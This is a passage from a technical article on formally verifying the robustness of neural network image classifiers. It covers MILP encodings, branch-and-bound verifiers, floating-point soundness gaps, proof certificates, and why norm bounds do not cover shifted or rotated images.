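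Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on a finished network with fixed weights. Developers go on training real networks after deployment, so the bound has to be recomputed for each new version. The guarantee also assumes that the total change to the input is below Φ. That is plausible for sensor noise, but they warn that it does not describe a rescaled or rotated image.

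## MIPVerify: the exact bound for a single image, and how far exact solving now reaches

Computing the bound for a single image takes only one copy of the network's constraints, so exact answers become possible for much larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues wrote MIPVerify for this case. It builds a MILP and passes it to a solver such as Gurobi. Their preprint appeared in 2017, the same year as Cheng and colleagues' definition, and ICLR published it in 2019.

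For an image x that the network assigns to class m, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i(x')\ge s_m(x')\ \text{ for at least one } i\ne m,\qquad 0\le x'_j\le 1.$$

The optimum is the minimum adversarial distortion, which equals the maximum perturbation bound for that image when k = 1. The confidence ratio has no effect because only one input is considered.

The 1-norm objective needs one extra variable per pixel, as in the class-wide program. The ∞-norm objective needs only one extra variable, t, for the whole image. The constraints t ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and t ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ apply to every pixel j, so the smallest possible t is the largest change to any pixel. Neither norm adds binary variables. The 2-norm, or Euclidean distance, makes the objective quadratic, so it requires a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

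The alternative is a binary search over the radius, where each step checks only whether any image within a fixed radius changes the class. Starting from the range 0 to 0.4, nine checks locate the minimum to within 0.001. However, some checks are much harder than others, and the search stops if the solver cannot complete one.

### Removing binary variables before the search

Cheng and colleagues used the same constant M in both directions for each ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues use the lower bound l and the upper bound u of the weighted sum z separately:

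$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z-l(1-b),\qquad h\le ub.$$

The two versions are equivalent when b is a whole number, but the separate bounds are tighter when b is fractional, which the relaxation allows. In the four-pixel network, the weighted sum of h₁ lies between −0.5 and 1.5 over all valid images. When the sum is 0, the real neuron outputs 0. The relaxation allows outputs up to 0.75 with M = 1.5, but only up to 0.375 with separate bounds.

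The bounds also determine which ReLUs need a binary variable. If u is at most 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs z, so neither case needs one. A ReLU needs a binary variable only if it is unstable, meaning that l is below 0 and u is above 0. Whether a ReLU is unstable depends on the set of inputs considered. For a fixed image and radius, MIPVerify computes the bounds over the norm ball alone instead of over all valid images.

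For the earlier image (0, 1, 0, 0) and a 1-norm distance of at most 0.3, pixel x₂ stays between 0.7 and 1, and x₁ and x₃ stay between 0 and 0.3. By interval arithmetic, x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so h₁ is always active and lies in that range. Similarly, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and −0.4, so h₂ is always inactive. Neither neuron needs a binary variable. The stroke score is x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 throughout the ball, and an ordinary linear program finds its minimum of 0.2 at (0, 0.7, 0, 0), the tie at distance 0.3.

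When the solver minimises the distance, it starts without a radius, but the distance to any misclassified image can serve as one. The network classifies the image (0, 0.5, 0, 0), at distance 0.5, as "empty", so the minimum is at most 0.5. Within that distance, x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 is never negative and x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so both ReLUs are again stable and one linear program gives the exact bound of 0.3.

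Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so MIPVerify uses what Tjeng and colleagues call progressive bounds tightening. It starts with interval arithmetic and solves a slower linear program only for neurons that still look unstable. In the example above, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of −0.4 on x₁ − x₂. This bound is loose, because reaching it would take a change of 0.3 in each of two pixels, and the total of 0.6 exceeds the 1-norm limit. A linear program that includes the limit gives −0.7, but it isn't needed because −0.4 already shows that h₂ is inactive. At a distance of 0.6, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.2, which leaves h₂ unstable. The linear program gives −0.4, which shows that h₂ is inactive and needs no binary variable. In the ∞-norm, the first layer never needs the linear program, because the pixels vary independently and interval arithmetic is exact there.

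MIPVerify could also solve a small MILP for each neuron to bound its value, as Cheng and colleagues did with their look-back over earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver stopped early still gives a valid upper bound on the neuron's value, though perhaps a loose one. Cheng and colleagues had held that the solver must finish each MILP.

MIPVerify also reduces the problem at the last layer. If one class's highest possible score in the norm ball is below another's lowest possible score, the network cannot predict the first class for any input in the ball, so MIPVerify drops that class from the problem.

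### What MIPVerify achieved

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each technique by removing it. These tests also substituted for a direct comparison with other groups' MILP verifiers, because those groups had not released their code. The test network classifies MNIST digits, has 4,804 ReLUs, and was trained with a method designed to make robustness provable. For each image, the solver checked whether an ∞-norm perturbation of at most 0.1 could cause a misclassification. The times are averages per image.

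| technique removed | computing bounds (s) | solving the MILP (s) | total (s) | images unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0% |
| progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 0% |
| restricted input region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
| separate lower and upper bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 3.00% |

The row for the restricted region excludes the 3,593 seconds the verifier spent computing bounds over all valid images. It computes these bounds once and reuses them. With all the techniques in place, the solver did not need to branch for more than 95% of images.

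The run covered the full test set of 10,000 images in about ten hours on eight processors. It produced a misclassified image within the radius for 4.38% of them and a proof of robustness for the rest. This was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier at that radius. Previously, the figure was known only to lie between 4.11%, the share of images that a strong attack had broken, and 5.82%, the share that the best earlier method could not prove robust. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

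The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. It did worse at larger radii. On a network trained for a radius of 0.4, it fooled the network on 39.22% of the images, while 48.98% were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable images it missed had a minimum distortion close to the permitted radius, so a developer who relies on attacks alone is most likely to be misled about images like these.

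The largest network in these experiments had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For all but 0.31% of the images, MIPVerify determined within 20 minutes whether a perturbation with an ∞-norm of at most 8/255 could cause a misclassification. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the unperturbed photographs.

Network size was a poor predictor of solving time. The first four networks in the table are MNIST classifiers tested at radius 0.1, and the last is the CIFAR-10 network, tested at radius 8/255.

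| network | ReLUs | unstable ReLUs (average) | classes eliminated (average) | time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| same architecture, trained on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| larger convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| one hidden layer, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |
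| CIFAR-10 network | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and takes almost 40 times as long. The network with only 500 ReLUs is the slowest, because more than half of them are unstable and the bounds never eliminate a class. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to solve time than total size, but an imperfect one, since the CIFAR-10 network has the most unstable ReLUs and is still fast.

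Training can therefore make a network easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero. The error on clean images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of images the solver did not finish fell from 16% to 3%.

### Stronger constraints for each neuron

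MIPVerify's figures are now out of date, partly because MILP encodings have improved. Separate bounds give the tightest linear constraints for a ReLU if the weighted sum z is treated as a single free variable. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) showed that tighter constraints exist when z combines several inputs, because the big-M constraints depend only on the value of z and ignore which inputs produced it.

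One example is the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0), the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 0.25, an error of 0.25. Adding the constraint that the output is at most 0.5x₂, which the neuron satisfies for every input in this range, removes this error. In general, the relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large, because it can reach γn/2 for a neuron that adds up n inputs (n even), each between −γ and γ.

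The same idea solves the four-pixel problem without branching, even with bounds computed over all valid images. The first relaxation reached only 0.2 because it allowed the false value h₂ = 0.1. Since x₂ is never negative, x₁ − x₂ never exceeds x₁, so we can add the constraint h₂ ≤ x₁. At the false solution x₁ is 0, so the constraint forces h₂ to be 0. The optimum of the relaxation then rises to 0.3, the exact bound.

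The number of such constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so listing them all is impractical. Anderson and colleagues instead add them as cutting planes. After each relaxation is solved, a routine searches for a constraint that the fractional solution violates. The search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. They report that a few rounds of this reduced Gurobi's solving time on MNIST verification problems by orders of magnitude.

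Finding good formulations takes expertise, and Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to automate the search in *FormuEvo*. A language model rewrites the program, Gurobi measures how fast each version runs on sample instances, and the fastest versions go into the next round. They tested the method on seven problems, including neural network verification, and the largest speed-up across the seven was 5.5-fold.

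### Branch-and-bound on graphics processors

Verifiers that run branch-and-bound with bounds that take less computation now outperform general MILP solvers on most questions at a fixed radius. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A fast approximate method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of its strongest rival, over the whole norm ball. A positive bound proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. If the bound is negative, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive. Fixing the neuron's state usually gives each case a better bound. The proof is complete when every remaining case has a positive bound.

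In the four-pixel network, such a verifier can prove a 1-norm radius of 0.25 around (0, 1, 0, 0) in one step. Within that radius, the lowest value of h₁ is 0.25 and the highest value of h₂ is 0, so the stroke score exceeds the fixed score of 0.2 by at least 0.05. The calculation doesn't require solving an optimisation program. Such calculations suit graphics processors, which can handle many subproblems at once, whereas a MILP solver must solve a linear program at each node.

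The leading verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) compared it with a full MILP encoding on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. Both verified 40% of the images at an ∞-norm radius of 0.026, but α,β-CROWN averaged 1,026 seconds per image and the MILP 6,100. Liao and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, matching the ReLU count and radius of the largest MIPVerify experiment. It settled each of the first 100 images in about two seconds. Their hardware was much more powerful than the eight processors used for MIPVerify, so the verification method accounts for only part of the difference in speed.

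VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a broader comparison. According to Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the four competitions up to 2024. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, which matters when some verifiers use graphics processors and others do not. The next edition was due in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

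Competition results are less informative about hard problems. The usual time limit is 300 seconds, and Liao and colleagues argue that recent benchmarks have favoured instances that a verifier can solve within tens of seconds. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, raising the limit for α,β-CROWN from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of verified images only from 33% to 40%. Attacks had ruled out robustness for 10% of images, so half of all images remained undecided. Each additional ReLU the verifier has to split can double the number of cases, while the number it can check grows only in proportion to the time available.

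### Mixed-integer programs with few binary variables

MILP solvers have become more competitive again on these hard problems by treating only a few ReLUs exactly. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. For the images it leaves undecided, they go layer by layer and bound each neuron with a separate MILP. Each MILP uses binary variables for a small selection of ReLUs and keeps the linear relaxation for the rest. They then use the tighter bounds to compute those of the next layer.

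Whether this works depends on which ReLUs get binary variables. For each neuron, the method first solves the program with no binary variables, which gives some ReLUs outputs that the real neurons could not produce. It then estimates how much correcting each of these outputs would improve the bound, and gives binary variables to the ReLUs with the highest estimates. Liao and colleagues prove that the estimate for a ReLU is never smaller than the improvement from treating that ReLU alone exactly, so a ReLU with an estimate of zero can be left out at this stage. In their test, four ReLUs chosen this way gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by an earlier rule.

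The table gives the share of undecided images among the first 100, with the average time per image in brackets.

| network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, limit 30 s | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | α,β-CROWN, then partial MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 22% (9 s) | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |
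| CIFAR-10, trained for provable robustness | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) |

On the first three networks, which were not trained to be easy to verify, the combination clearly works better than giving α,β-CROWN more time. It is still not exact, because a partial MILP can prove robustness but leaves the image undecided when its relaxation is too loose.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) saves time by extending the MIPVerify encoding to several images at once. Even the two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in the ∞-norm, so merging the images' norm balls at the input would include too many unrelated images. The paper's verifier, BaVerLy, therefore analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, where images of the same class have become more alike, and analyses them as a group from there. If the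 joint proof fails, BaVerLy separates out the image that may be vulnerable and continues with the others. Given enough time, it still gives a definite answer for every image. It was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one, and in the best case it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

Gains within a single branch-and-bound run are smaller. Ren and colleagues observe that the margin usually improves with every split along a branch. Their verifier therefore splits several ReLUs at once, then searches for the point where the margin turns positive. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

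### A proof at one radius and an exact bound

Nearly all of these results concern a fixed radius. For the MNIST network with an adversarial error of 4.38%, the proofs show that the minimum distortion of the other 95.62% of images is greater than 0.1, but not how much greater. To find the exact bound, the solver must give answers for radii right up to the distance of the nearest misclassified image, where the margin is close to zero and approximate bounds are least likely to suffice.

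More ReLUs also become unstable as the radius grows. Tjeng and colleagues found that in the 4,804-ReLU network, which was trained for a radius of 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rises sharply once the radius exceeds 0.102. The training makes verification easy at the radius the developers chose, but not at larger ones, where the exact minimum lies for most images.

Tjeng and colleagues compared exact minimum distortions with the lower bounds from faster methods. Every run finished, but the networks had only two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They also grouped the vulnerable images of several 4,804-ReLU networks by minimum distortion, in intervals of 0.01. For those images, the minimum lies within the radius for which each network was trained.

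Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, show how hard verification can be near the radius where robustness ends. They searched for the largest safe ∞-norm radius around ten MNIST images on three small networks, the largest with four layers of 256 neurons. They tried radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then moved in steps of 0.002 towards the point where robustness ends. With a limit of one hour per query, 474 of 798 queries timed out, many of them near that point. They used the open-source solver SYMPHONY because it can reuse the search tree of an earlier problem, a technique called warm-starting. SYMPHONY lacks the refinements of current verifiers, so a better solver would solve more queries in the same time.

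Warm-starting suits a search over radii because a new radius changes only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. The lower bounds from the old tree are linear functions of those constants, so the solver can recalculate them for the new radius instead of starting again. On the smallest network, warm-starting from a radius proven safe to a larger safe radius cut the average time from 538 to 16 seconds. Bosman and colleagues report that warm starts solved 300 of the 474 questions that had timed out, although their breakdown by category adds up to only 255. Where both radii had counterexamples, warm starts were usually slower, and the average time rose from 142 to 731 seconds. It is also unclear how much of the speedup would remain in a verifier like MIPVerify, which computes new neuron bounds for every radius and so changes more than the right-hand side.

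On this evidence, computing an exact bound for a single image is realistic for networks with a few dozen hidden neurons. For networks with thousands, it depends on whether most ReLUs remain stable out to the nearest misclassified image. This is more likely if the network was trained for provable robustness or the image is close to the decision boundary. For other networks, the practical result is two radii, one proven to contain no misclassified image and a larger one at which a misclassified image has been found.

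Class-wide bounds have benefited much less from this progress, because their inputs are not confined to a small norm ball around a known image, which would keep the ReLUs stable. Liao and colleagues expect almost all ReLUs to be unstable in such problems, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that verifiers for all inputs still do not handle networks as large as single-image verifiers can.

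## When rounding and solver tolerances undermine the bound

The bound of 0.3 for the four-pixel image is exact because it was computed with exact arithmetic. Solvers and neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Solvers also accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. The reported bound can therefore be wrong, and even a bound that is correct for the network's formulas can be wrong for the program that runs on a chip.

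### What a solver accepts as zero

Because of rounding, a solver cannot require a binary variable to equal exactly 0 or 1. Gurobi's default integrality tolerance, the permitted distance from a whole number, is 10⁻⁵, and its default feasibility tolerance, the permitted violation of a constraint, is 10⁻⁶ (Gurobi, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*). CPLEX has the same defaults (IBM, *integrality tolerance* and *feasibility tolerance*).

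A big-M constraint can magnify such a small deviation. The constraint h ≤ Mb should force an inactive neuron to output 0. With M = 10,000 and b = 0.00001, the solver treats b as 0, but the constraint lets h be as large as 0.1. In the four-pixel network, h₂ could then take the same false value of 0.1 as in the first relaxation, so the solver could report a bound of 0.2 instead of 0.3. With M = 1, the same deviation lets h₂ reach only 0.00001, and the bound drops to about 0.29999.

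A small M therefore protects the result as well as speeding up the search. Gurobi calls the leak "trickle flow" in its documentation of the *IntegralityFocus* parameter. Tightening the tolerance also reduces the leak. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* parameter can be set as low as 10⁻⁹, which would cut the leak at M = 10,000 to 0.00001, but Gurobi warns that very tight values may significantly increase the running time. CPLEX accepts a tolerance of zero, though IBM notes that rounding may still leave small deviations.

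An error of this kind makes the bound too small, which is the safe direction, and it is easy to detect. Running the network on the reported image (0, 0.8, 0, 0) gives a stroke score of 0.3, so the prediction has not changed. However, an engineer cannot treat the tolerance as a safety margin because, as Gurobi points out, the solver may accept slightly infeasible solutions but does not search for them.

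The dangerous error is a missed counterexample, which makes the bound too large. Rounding can cause this by pushing a branch's lower bound too high, so that the solver discards the branch even though it contains the smallest perturbation. In a check at a fixed radius, the solver can also miss a counterexample by wrongly reporting that the problem is infeasible, which is taken to mean that the classifier is robust at that radius.

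Gurobi demonstrates a failure of the second kind on an ordinary linear program. It multiplied the columns of the constraint matrix by random factors and changed the variables to match, which leaves the problem mathematically the same. The solver still found the original optimum with factors of up to 10³ and up to 10⁷, although at 10⁷ it warned of large constraint violations. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the model was "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi attributes this to fixed tolerances and poor scaling, not a bug. It recommends keeping the coefficients within about six orders of magnitude, which is hard with a large M. Tightening the tolerances does not reliably help, since IBM warns that too low a feasibility tolerance can make CPLEX report a false infeasibility.

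Users cannot easily rule out such errors from the solver's output. They can check a linear program's final solution against the optimality conditions, but Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that no simple check exists for mixed-integer programs and that the company cannot prove mathematically that the returned solution is optimal.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

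Even a perfect solver would compute the bound for a network that uses exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Its result can therefore depend on the order in which it adds, which may vary on a parallel processor. For example, the image (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0) has an exact stroke score of 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, which ties with "empty". In standard double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, subtracting 0.5 from 0.4 and then adding 0.3 preserves the tie. Adding 0.4 and 0.3 first and then subtracting 0.5 gives 0.19999999999999996, so "empty" wins.

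Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such differences could produce counterexamples to MIPVerify's results on ordinary trained networks. They used one MNIST classifier and one CIFAR-10 classifier, and for each took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched for a misclassified image within the certified radius. They repeated the search for five convolution implementations available in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 searches succeeded for each classifier and implementation.

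| implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Altogether they contradicted 82 of 320 verdicts. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, accounts for 32 of these. For three images, the search succeeded on all five implementations, with the wrong class leading by at most 0.0000035 in the first four and by up to 0.0007 with Winograd. The overall rate is a poor guide to typical images, because each image was deliberately dimmed to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify. But an exact maximum perturbation bound always reaches that edge, since it extends to the nearest tie.

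Rounding can do much more damage when someone designs the network to exploit it. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues added a hidden function to an MNIST classifier. MIPVerify had found an adversarial error of 4.38% for the original classifier. Changing one pixel by at most 0.05 activates the function, which replaces the predicted digit with another, so the correct adversarial error at a radius of 0.1 is 100%. MIPVerify, running with Gurobi, still reported 4.38% because a rounding error in the solver hid the function. MIPVerify also gave wrong results for a simpler network when running with CPLEX and with the open-source solver GLPK.

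Zombori and colleagues propose defending against this attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The change disables the hidden function in about half of all cases. In a copy where the function survived, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and argue that a reliable verifier must account for every detail of how the network runs, including each order of addition that parallel hardware might use.

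Better arithmetic inside the verifier closes only part of this gap. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a method for checking neural network computations across different hardware, notes that proofs about real numbers can certify networks that fail in floating-point execution. The numerical results of deployed systems also vary with the order of sums, the merging of operations and the scheduling of tasks. A malicious designer could use these differences to make a network behave as verified in one computing environment and differently in another. Some libraries force every machine to produce identical results, but *TAO* describes the loss of performance and the engineering effort as non-trivial.

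### Margins and safe rounding

The simplest remedy is to require a margin. If every score the running network computes is within E of its exact value, a class that leads by more than 2E in exact arithmetic also leads in the running network. For the four-pixel image, the stroke score must stay above 0.2 + 2E, which shrinks the bound from 0.3 to 0.3 − 2E. The bound is 0.299998 when E = 0.000001 and 0.2992 when E = 0.0004, so the loss is negligible for most purposes.

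The hard part is proving a value for E. Jia and Rinard reject arbitrary margins, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, because the error may exceed the amount subtracted. A designer can also increase the rounding errors by scaling up a network's scores. A margin must also cover the solver's own errors, which E does not include. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that guarantees proved in real arithmetic can fail when the deployed network runs in floating point, with a larger discrepancy at 16-bit precision. It also gives conditions under which a certificate remains sound. Its certificates use limits on how fast the scores can change with the input, so they provide a lower bound on the safe radius and generally not the exact value.

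Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove the solver's rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough for the large computations in a neural network. The verifier would also have to compute every neuron bound exactly, and the result would hold only for a network that ran in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep-learning library that offered this.

Outward rounding takes less computation. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. A case very close to a tie may remain undecided, but rounding cannot produce a false proof. However, switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip can invalidate this guarantee, so Jia and Rinard want verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Rounding errors also affect verifiers that do not use a MILP solver. In *Towards Continuous Constraint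 Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot note that most leading verifiers compute neuron bounds layer by layer, and find a significant gap between the soundness of these methods in theory and in their implementations.

A developer can also change the network instead of the verifier, by quantising it. This restricts weights and neuron outputs to a coarse grid, so the network can run on integers. Integer addition gives the same result in every order as long as no number exceeds the chip's range. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the bit-by-bit behaviour of such a network as a MILP. The bound then applies to the operations the chip performs, though it is still subject to the solver's tolerances. The developer has to train and deploy the quantised version, because its bound does not carry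 over to the original.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof of robustness can go unnoticed, even in a competition. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the usual benchmarks do not include the correct answers, so when no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the tools that claim a proof are right. The paper provides a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. A verifier that declares one of these cases robust has an error, but one that passes them all may still have errors.

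A proof certificate allows a separate program to check each individual result. Consider the claim that no image within a 1-norm distance of 0.25 of (0, 1, 0, 0) changes the prediction. Within that distance h₁ is always active and h₂ always inactive, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

$$x_2+x_3\le 0.7,\qquad -x_2\le -0.75,\qquad -x_3\le 0.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is impossible. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1, which are the number of times the checker counts each inequality in the sum. It is called a Farkas certificate, and one exists for every infeasible system of linear inequalities like this one. In a branch-and-bound proof, each discarded branch needs its own certificate, and the checker must also confirm that the branches cover all cases and that the neuron bounds are valid.

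A certificate can be checked without relying on the solver that found its multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds a verification method on such certificates, written as exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Both papers support their methods with small worked examples, and the second explicitly makes no performance claims, so they do not show that exact certificates are practical for a network with thousands of ReLUs.

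Proof-producing verifiers have progressed further in practice. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou, a complete verifier, with a solver for logical formulas. It writes proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read, and these proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. Proofs can be very long, so *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove facts the verifier learned but the proof does not need. The best algorithm cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

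The remaining risk is an error in the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers verifying a mature neural network verifier directly close to infeasible, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. A checker is much smaller, and the paper describes the first certified one for neural network verification. Even a flawless checker confirms only the statement in the proof. If that statement is about a network that computes with exact real numbers, it may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its results.

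### Verifying the program itself

The most direct way to remove that difference is to verify the code that will run, with its rounding and its order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of neural network programs. Some of the tools' verdicts were wrong, and other runs exceeded the time limit. This approach addresses the right problem for deployment, but it loses much of what makes MILP verification fast, because a neuron that is linear in exact arithmetic becomes a long series of rounded operations. The proof may also no longer hold after a change of compiler or hardware.

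### A correct bound and a rotated image

These methods make it more certain that a stated guarantee is true, but they don't extend it to other inputs. The quarter turn from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) lowers the stroke score from 0.5 to −1 and changes the prediction to "empty". The bound of 0.3 is still correct, because the turn changes the input by a total of 2. With an exact solver, a certified proof and a network free of rounding errors, the bound and the wrong prediction would be the same.

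## Why a norm bound does not cover a shifted, rotated or rescaled image

In the last sentence of their paper, Cheng and colleagues call for further measures of resilience because perturbation bounds do not generally cover scaling or rotation. They do not explain why, but the reason is that the guarantee applies only while the total change stays below Φ, and a rotation usually exceeds that. The bound remains true, but it does not determine whether the rotated image keeps its class.

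A class-wide bound has the same limitation, although it holds for all inputs, including rotated ones. It compares a rotated image only with noisy copies of that image, not with the upright original. The four-pixel network wrongly classifies the quarter-turned image (1, 0, 0, 0) as "empty", with a score lead of 1.2. This is well above the confidence condition of 0.3 in the earlier example, so the class-wide bound of 0.15 applies. Noise below 0.15 therefore cannot change the wrong answer that the rotation caused.

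### How far a transformation moves the pixel values

For a shift, the distance has a simple formula. Let Sx be the image x after a shift by one whole pixel in some direction. For a shift by a fraction t of a pixel, linear interpolation mixes each pixel's old value with that of its neighbour, in the proportions 1 − t and t:

$$x(t)=(1-t)\,x+t\,Sx,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Subtracting x leaves t(Sx − x), so

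$$\|x(t)-x\|_1=t\,\|Sx-x\|_1,$$

and a bound Φ covers exactly the shifts with

$$t<\frac{\Phi}{\|Sx-x\|_1}.$$

The denominator adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels along the direction of the shift. It is zero for a uniformly grey image, if the same grey enters at the border, and large for an image with sharp edges. A white vertical stroke 16 pixels tall on a black background has two edges in every row, so shifting it sideways by one pixel changes the pixel values by a total of 32. The largest perturbation that Cheng and colleagues ruled out for a handwritten digit had size 0.1. If that figure is a 1-norm, as in their definition, it would cover a shift of this stroke by about 0.003 of a pixel.

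The same derivation works in the ∞-norm, where the denominator is the largest single difference between neighbouring pixels. For an image with a full black-to-white edge, a proof at radius 0.1, such as those MIPVerify produced for MNIST, covers shifts of less than a tenth of a pixel. The CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 covers shifts of about 0.03 of a pixel for such an image, or 0.16 of a pixel if the strongest edge has a contrast of 0.2.

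Rotation and scaling move different parts of the image by different amounts. A rotation by θ radians moves a point at distance r from the centre by about rθ, and scaling by a factor s moves it by |s − 1|r. A stroke ten pixels from the centre therefore moves by one pixel under a rotation of 5.7 degrees or an enlargement of 10%. At twice the resolution, the same rotation moves the stroke by two pixels, so the range of angles that a given ∞-norm bound covers tends to shrink as images get sharper and larger.

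Changes in contrast or brightness fit into a norm ball more easily than shifts, rotations or rescalings. Multiplying every pixel by a contrast factor c changes the image by |1 − c|·‖x‖₁ in the 1-norm. Adding a brightness β to all n pixels changes it by n|β|, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. In the ∞-norm, the brightness change is |β| regardless of n, so an ∞-norm bound of 0.1 covers every uniform brightening or darkening of less than 0.1.

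A gain error in a distance sensor is like a contrast change in a camera image. A sensor with gain error g reports (1 + g) times the true value, which changes the input by |g|·‖x‖₁. Suppose the game-playing agent with 27 inputs and a bound of 0.1537 has readings that run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. The readings total 13.5, so the bound covers gain errors below 1.1%. If every reading were at its maximum, the bound would still cover errors below 0.57%. A sensor contract can therefore include gain errors without any new theory, because the readings have a known upper limit. The same reasoning does not work for a crooked mount. The agent's nine sensors point in different directions, and if the mount turns by the angle between two of them, each sensor points where its neighbour did. This shifts the readings from sensor to sensor, and a reading can change from one end of its range to the other.

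### The four-pixel image under seven transformations

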